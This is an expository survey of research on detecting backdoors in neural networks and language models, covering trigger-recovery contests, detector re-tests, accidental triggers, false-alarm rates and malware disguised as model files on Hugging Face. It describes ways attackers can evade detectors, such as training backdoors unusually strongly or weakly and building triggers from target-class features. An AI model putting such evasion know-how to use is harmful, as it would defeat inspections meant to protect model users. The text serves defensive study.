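*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports that many contestants reached a REASR close to 1.0 on the Pythia models used in the challenge. The best recall was only about 0.17, while randomly sampled text scored 0.14 because short phrases overlap by chance. Khilar reports a recall of about 0.16, also close to that of random sentences. The challenge's three baselines, all standard search methods, had a recall of 0.105 to 0.131, which is worse than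 random text, and a REASR below 0.06. The contestants therefore made great progress in producing the payloads but almost none in finding the planted triggers.

The large number of possible prompts helps to explain this. Only ten prompts were planted for each payload, and the prompts that work probably far outnumber them, as in the earlier example of four-token phrases. A search that rewards any prompt that produces the payload will settle on the first working prompt it finds, and nothing guides it towards the planted ones.

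Some of the strings may also have been unrelated to the backdoors, because a suitable prompt, such as a direct request, can make a clean language model write almost any short sentence. An inspector who knows the payload should therefore try each recovered string on a clean model of the same kind. If the string also produces the payload there, it is not evidence of a backdoor.

The scoring did little to discourage such strings. The organisers ranked contestants by the average of recall and REASR, so someone with a REASR of 1.0 and a recall of 0.17 would score 0.585. A contestant who recovered half of the planted triggers perfectly and found nothing for the rest would score about 0.5 on both measures and rank lower. Yet the second contestant's work would be far more useful to an inspector who wants to filter an attacker's messages.

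The challenge is strong evidence that producing a payload and recovering its trigger are separate achievements. It is weaker evidence on whether an inspector can tell a Trojan network from a clean one, since every model contained backdoors. An attacker would also not normally release a model with 1,000 backdoors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

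Rando and colleagues describe a more successful contest, held in 2024 at the SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning, in which one team recovered a planted trigger exactly. Its contestants could compare five backdoored models with a common base. The Pythia contestants had no such set, which may explain part of the difference. Khilar mentions a later attempt in which a model trained to read weight changes recovered none of 100 triggers.

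### Asking people to recognise a trigger

A second SaTML contest in 2024 tested whether people could recognise a backdoor's trigger from a recovered image of it. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ResNet-50 classifier and told the contestants about 12 of them. They showed the recovered images to 100 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

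Members of the TrojAI test team entered a method called FEUD. It searches for a patch, describes the patch in words with an image-captioning model, and uses an image generator to make a more natural picture from the patch and its description. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. The table gives some of its results.

| Trigger | Attack success | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
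| Picture of a clownfish | 93.3% | 92% |
| Picture of a strawberry | 92.0% | 17% |
| Texture of elephant skin over the whole image | 100% | 5% |
| Texture of wood grain over the whole image | 82.0% | 5% |
| A real sandwich in the scene | 37.2% | 88% |
| A real fork in the scene | 30.8% | 85% |
| A real apple in the scene | 38.7% | 3% |

Reliable triggers were not always easy to recognise. Almost nobody identified the elephant-skin texture, which worked every time, while most people identified the fork, which worked less than a third of the time. Similarly, weak backdoors in the question-answering models were nearly as easy to detect as strong ones.

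Some failures suggest the search found features of the target class instead of the trigger. One backdoor used a jaguar-fur texture to make the network classify images as "vizsla", a breed of dog. FEUD's description of the recovered trigger was a dog standing in the grass. FEUD is designed to suppress features of the target class, but evidently did not always succeed. An inspector who relied on this result would learn the target class but look for the wrong trigger.

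### Re-tests that change how the backdoor was trained

Developers usually test their published detectors on backdoors they trained themselves with ordinary settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) instead tests detectors on backdoors trained unusually strongly or weakly. An attacker can produce these without changing the trigger, by varying the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Detectors that did well at moderate strength performed poorly at the extremes. In the largest drop, the accuracy of a detector called Meta Classifier fell from 100% to 0% on models trained with HSOL, a collection of hateful and offensive messages.

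If all the models in such a test have backdoors, an accuracy of 0% means that the detector labeled every one as clean. Detectors that learn from example models are especially prone to this failure. If the examples all come from moderate training, the detector may learn what moderate training looks like and treat anything else as unfamiliar. An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the detector's internal rules.

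TrojAI's analysis supports the general finding, since training passes, batch size and learning rate also affected its detectors. The organisers had varied these settings to make the collections more diverse, without targeting any particular detector. Together, the two pieces of evidence make it unlikely that the 2024 result was limited to a few language classifiers. They don't show that every detector would fall to 0%, and the mostly small losses on weak question-answering backdoors are a counterexample.

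The training text can matter as much as the training strength. The TrojAI team studied 40 language models, including some it had rejected from the April 2024 round, and trained linear probes to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 on backdoors whose training examples always placed the payload directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the payload appeared at a random place after it. The team trained the probes on labelled examples of the same trigger they had to recognise, so an inspector without such examples would probably do worse on both kinds of backdoor.

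A fair re-test therefore needs to vary the training as well as the trigger, and to include clean models trained with the same variations. Otherwise a detector may flag clean models as backdoored because their training was unusual, as Khilar's did at first with two models.

### What surveys agree on

Reviews of the field describe similar limits. Jin and colleagues observe that the attacks they review mostly took place in laboratory conditions, on typical image tasks and standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. Reese and colleagues write that much of the academic literature concentrates on simple attacks. The table combines the limits they list for trigger inversion and weight analysis with failures from the experiments on the other families.

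| Detector family | What the inspector needs | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Weights and usually some clean inputs | The trigger is small and consistent | Complex triggers, or several triggers for one class |
| Weight analysis | Weights and usually labelled example models or a trusted base | Backdoors change weight statistics in a recognisable way | Large networks with spare capacity, and unfamiliar training settings |
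| Classifiers of a network's outputs | Queries and many models trained for the same task | Clean and backdoored models answer chosen inputs differently | Suspects unlike the example models |
| Neuron stimulation | Weights and clean inputs | One neuron can switch on the payload | Backdoors that need several neurons together |
| Run-time filters | The inputs that reach the model in use | Triggered inputs cause unusual activity | No warning before a triggered input arrives |

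Because these families fail in different cases, Reese and colleagues recommend combining them with checks on where a model and its data came from. Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different models. Three detectors that all assume the trigger is a small patch would probably all miss a trigger that is a photo filter.

A survey can show which assumptions recur and which kinds of backdoor few people have tested, but counting favourable papers doesn't establish how reliable a detector is. If 50 papers report good results on patch triggers in CIFAR-10, they have tested much the same problem 50 times, and their agreement is little evidence that detection would work on a language model with a trigger based on meaning. The papers also use different thresholds, kinds of access and proportions of clean models, so an average of their detection rates would not describe any real inspection.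 Even a broad review like that of Abad and colleagues can report only the tests that researchers chose to run and publish.

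## Accidental triggers in ordinary models and the problem of false alarms

Some false alarms are plain mistakes. In others, the detector has found a pattern that does make a clean model misbehave. Such a pattern, called an accidental trigger or natural Trojan, works like a planted trigger although nobody tampered with the training. A successful search therefore doesn't prove an attack, and an inspector needs to know what the same search would find in clean models.

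### How honest training produces a trigger

A network learns any feature that helps it fit the training labels, including shortcuts that don't define the class. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs. Schools in the training pictures often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the network associates soccer fields with schools. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains more generally that an accidental trigger can arise when a strong pattern in clean training data is associated with one label. Poisoned data also contains such a pattern, put there by an attacker.

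In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe one trigger that arose from ordinary data and one that they planted. In networks trained on the unaltered ImageNet photographs, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change the answer to "tennis ball". They also pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. After training, a hat on another subject pushed the answer towards "cat". Every altered picture was still a correctly labelled cat, so even an inspector with the whole dataset might see nothing wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

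Reese and colleagues also tried to measure shortcuts directly. They trained a classifier on satellite pictures of about 60 kinds of site and compared its error rates under different conditions, using the score

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of pictures, n and n′ are the sizes of the groups, and p* is the error rate of both groups together. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest with a score of −14.3. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the score doesn't measure how much an adversary could gain. Error rates of 30% and 40% give −3.3 with 500 pictures in each group and −10.5 with 5,000. The two groups also contained different pictures, so the hour may only reflect where the satellite was.

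### What searches of clean models find

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and presumed clean. They found 315 accidental triggers, at least one in every model. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, found between 24 and 65, all patches. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a text model, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's label from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews.

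The table gives average success rates for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per classifier and reported the highest success rate, so the figures reflect the easiest target class tried for each network.

| Change to the picture | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced with half of another | 99.95% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 95.53% |
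| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Pattern blended into the picture | 86.39% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% |

The first row is weak evidence of a defect, since a person might also be unsure what to call a picture that is half cat and half airplane. The low figure for warping suggests that a warp that works as a trigger is better evidence of a planted backdoor than a patch that does.

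Most of these weaknesses seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and the weakest worked on about half of the images, compared with 10% by chance. An attacker could develop a trigger on a public model and use it against a private one trained on the same pictures.

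The TrojAI test team found weaker accidental triggers. It optimised patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, with each patch covering 5% to 15% of the sign to match the planted triggers. Apart from patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares and random noise of the same size did worse than the optimised patches. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. But the team started each search from a randomly chosen sign, whereas an inspector who searches every class will find the easiest one. The classifiers' training also included a defence against adversarial examples. The ImageNet patch that worked 93.82% of the time shows that accidental triggers in ordinary networks can exceed 80%.

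In a separate analysis, the test team looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had wrongly flagged. Over twelve rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (about 7%) met this criterion, ranging from 1% to 14% per round. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately altered inputs. In one round, half of the 36 wrongly flagged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, out of 11 collections in use. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the team did not establish that these models contained accidental triggers.

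There is no comparable figure for large language models. The final TrojAI report has a section on natural Trojans in these models, but its experiments use only planted triggers. One experiment used two poisoned versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, one with the trigger word "thick" and the other with "seriously". Each version attended more strongly to its own trigger than a clean version did. This difference might help distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary word, but the experiment used five prompts per trigger and required a clean model for comparison.

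### Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. Tao and colleagues distinguish it from an accidental trigger because it changes each pixel by at most a small amount and has no particular target class. An accidental trigger makes the network predict a chosen class, may be plainly visible, and may be a filter instead of a fixed pattern.

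However, their general definition of a backdoor is broader than this distinction suggests. It requires that the model be accurate, that one transformation send most inputs to a chosen class, and that people still see the original class in the transformed inputs. A universal perturbation aimed at one class meets all three conditions, so the two categories overlap. They differ mainly in the limits that the searcher places on the change.

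### Drawing a line between planted and accidental

Planted and accidental triggers also overlap in size, so size alone cannot separate them. In TrojAI's public collection of August 2020, the planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, ran ABS on the collection and found that it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models when they let it search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels. With a lower limit, ABS raises fewer false alarms but misses the large planted patches.

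EX-RAY therefore asks what a recovered trigger consists of. In one clean ImageNet model, a patch of 25 × 25 pixels made the network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, so the network was responding to real features of the bird. The method tests for this in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, also swaps the network's answers.
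2. Do the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the recovered trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, treat the trigger as accidental.

If the first set were features 3, 5 and 8 and the second were 3, 5 and 9, they would share two of their three features. A planted purple polygon should instead depend on features that have little to do with the difference between the two birds.

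With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 models with planted patches and 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 19, but it also cut the correct detections to 198 because it misclassified 56 planted triggers as natural. On TrojAI's hidden test models, the combination raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in the August 2020 round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in February 2021, so the improvement isn't limited to models that the developers could examine. An attacker could try to evade EX-RAY by building a trigger from features of the target class.

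Reese and colleagues count only two hard cases among 72 clean test models in the August 2020 round, where a hard case is a model that at least half of the teams' best entries misclassified. But Liu, Shen and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 public clean models had accidental triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. That figure is close to the false-alarm rate of a single detector before EX-RAY filtered its results.

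Searches for hidden networks and collisions need a similar threshold, because clean networks also have good orderings and collisions. Khilar sets the threshold using clean fine-tunes, which is safer than choosing a round number as long as those models resemble the one being tested.

### Whether the origin matters

Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that it matters whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally. Any network that separates two similar birds may confuse them when a beak appears in the wrong place, and its maker isn't to blame. Users can keep such a model and allow for the weakness, but should reject one that somebody sabotaged. Further training also removes a planted trigger more easily than an ambiguity between two classes. Goldwasser and colleagues add that only someone with the key can exploit their cryptographic backdoors, whereas anyone can look for a natural weakness. A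 vendor who planted one trigger may also have planted others that the search missed.

Tao and colleagues disagree and call accidental triggers "equally dangerous", because an attacker can use either kind. They compare them to ordinary software bugs, which need fixing whether or not a programmer left them on purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if a dataset contains a natural feature with a stronger effect than the planted trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first.

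The second position is more convincing for deciding whether to deploy a model. A patch that makes the model read stop signs as speed-limit signs is a hazard on the road, even if the model's training record is clean. But "equally dangerous" is too strong as a general rule, because the accidental patches in the TrojAI experiment worked less often than the planted ones, and an attacker has to search for them first. To decide whether to accuse a supplier or trust its other models, an inspector must know where the trigger came from. A working trigger isn't enough to establish that, so the inspector would need other evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data or unexplained changes from a trusted copy.

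Some repairs can be made without knowing whether a trigger was planted or accidental. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on correctly labeled images containing accidental trigger patches. The success rate of such patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers made from half of another picture still worked every time.

### False alarms among a million models

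Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, held about 2.1 million of them in January 2026. Suppose an inspector scans one million models, of which 100 are backdoored. The inspector's detector catches 88% of the backdoored models, the rate Bullwinkel and colleagues reported for their scanner, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, an optimistic assumption.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
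| Backdoored | 100 | 88 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 88 of 10,087 alarms are correct, or about one in 115. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 11,400 clean models. The scanner's published test included 13 clean models, but showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low would require testing roughly 34,000 without a false alarm.

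If a second detector had the same rates and made independent errors, about 77 backdoored and 100 clean models would fail both tests. But a clean model with a strong accidental trigger is likely to fail any test that looks for triggers, so many more than 100 clean models could fail both. Somebody would then have to examine each model that failed, without a reliable way to tell who, if anyone, planted its trigger.

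### What people have found in public repositories

Reports of "backdoored" models on public sites usually concern malicious code, not weights. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run when a user loads the file. The security company Rapid7 describes files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control software on the victim's computer this way. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded, though most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found files presented as adapter weights that collected sensitive data and contacted outside servers.

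In these cases the network's behaviour doesn't matter, and there may be no network at all. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a 10.2-kilobyte file disguised as a 24-layer language model, though it was about 30,000 times too small to be one. A scanner that looks for hidden commands could catch such a file, although Hugging Face's scanners missed this one. Scanning for commands cannot detect a backdoor in a network's weights, because the weights are only numbers.

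There appears to be no confirmed public case of somebody planting a backdoor in a shared model's weights to attack its users. The closest to a suspicious result comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with public weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a prompt that produced secure code until the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, after which the code had severe flaws. The Hacker News (2025) gives the rate of vulnerable code as 19% without trigger words and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the test covered 50 tasks and 121 sets of trigger words, with five runs of each prompt. If the 27.2% comes from one of those sets, it means 68 flawed programs in 250 runs, compared with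 about 48 at the normal rate.

That is far below the success rate of a typical planted trigger. Training the model to treat certain subjects as sensitive could have caused this by accident, and the test can't distinguish such an accident from sabotage.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that public models are free of backdoors. If 100 in a million were backdoored, a perfect inspection of 1,000 randomly chosen models would have less than a 10% chance of finding any. Real detectors are far from perfect, a victim might see only a single odd answer, and an investigator who found a trigger would struggle to prove that somebody had planted it. The lack of cases is stronger evidence that backdoors are not common, since the same inspection would find about ten if 1% of models had them. Attackers may also have little reason to tamper with weights while they can take over the whole computer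 with a file that runs commands when loaded.
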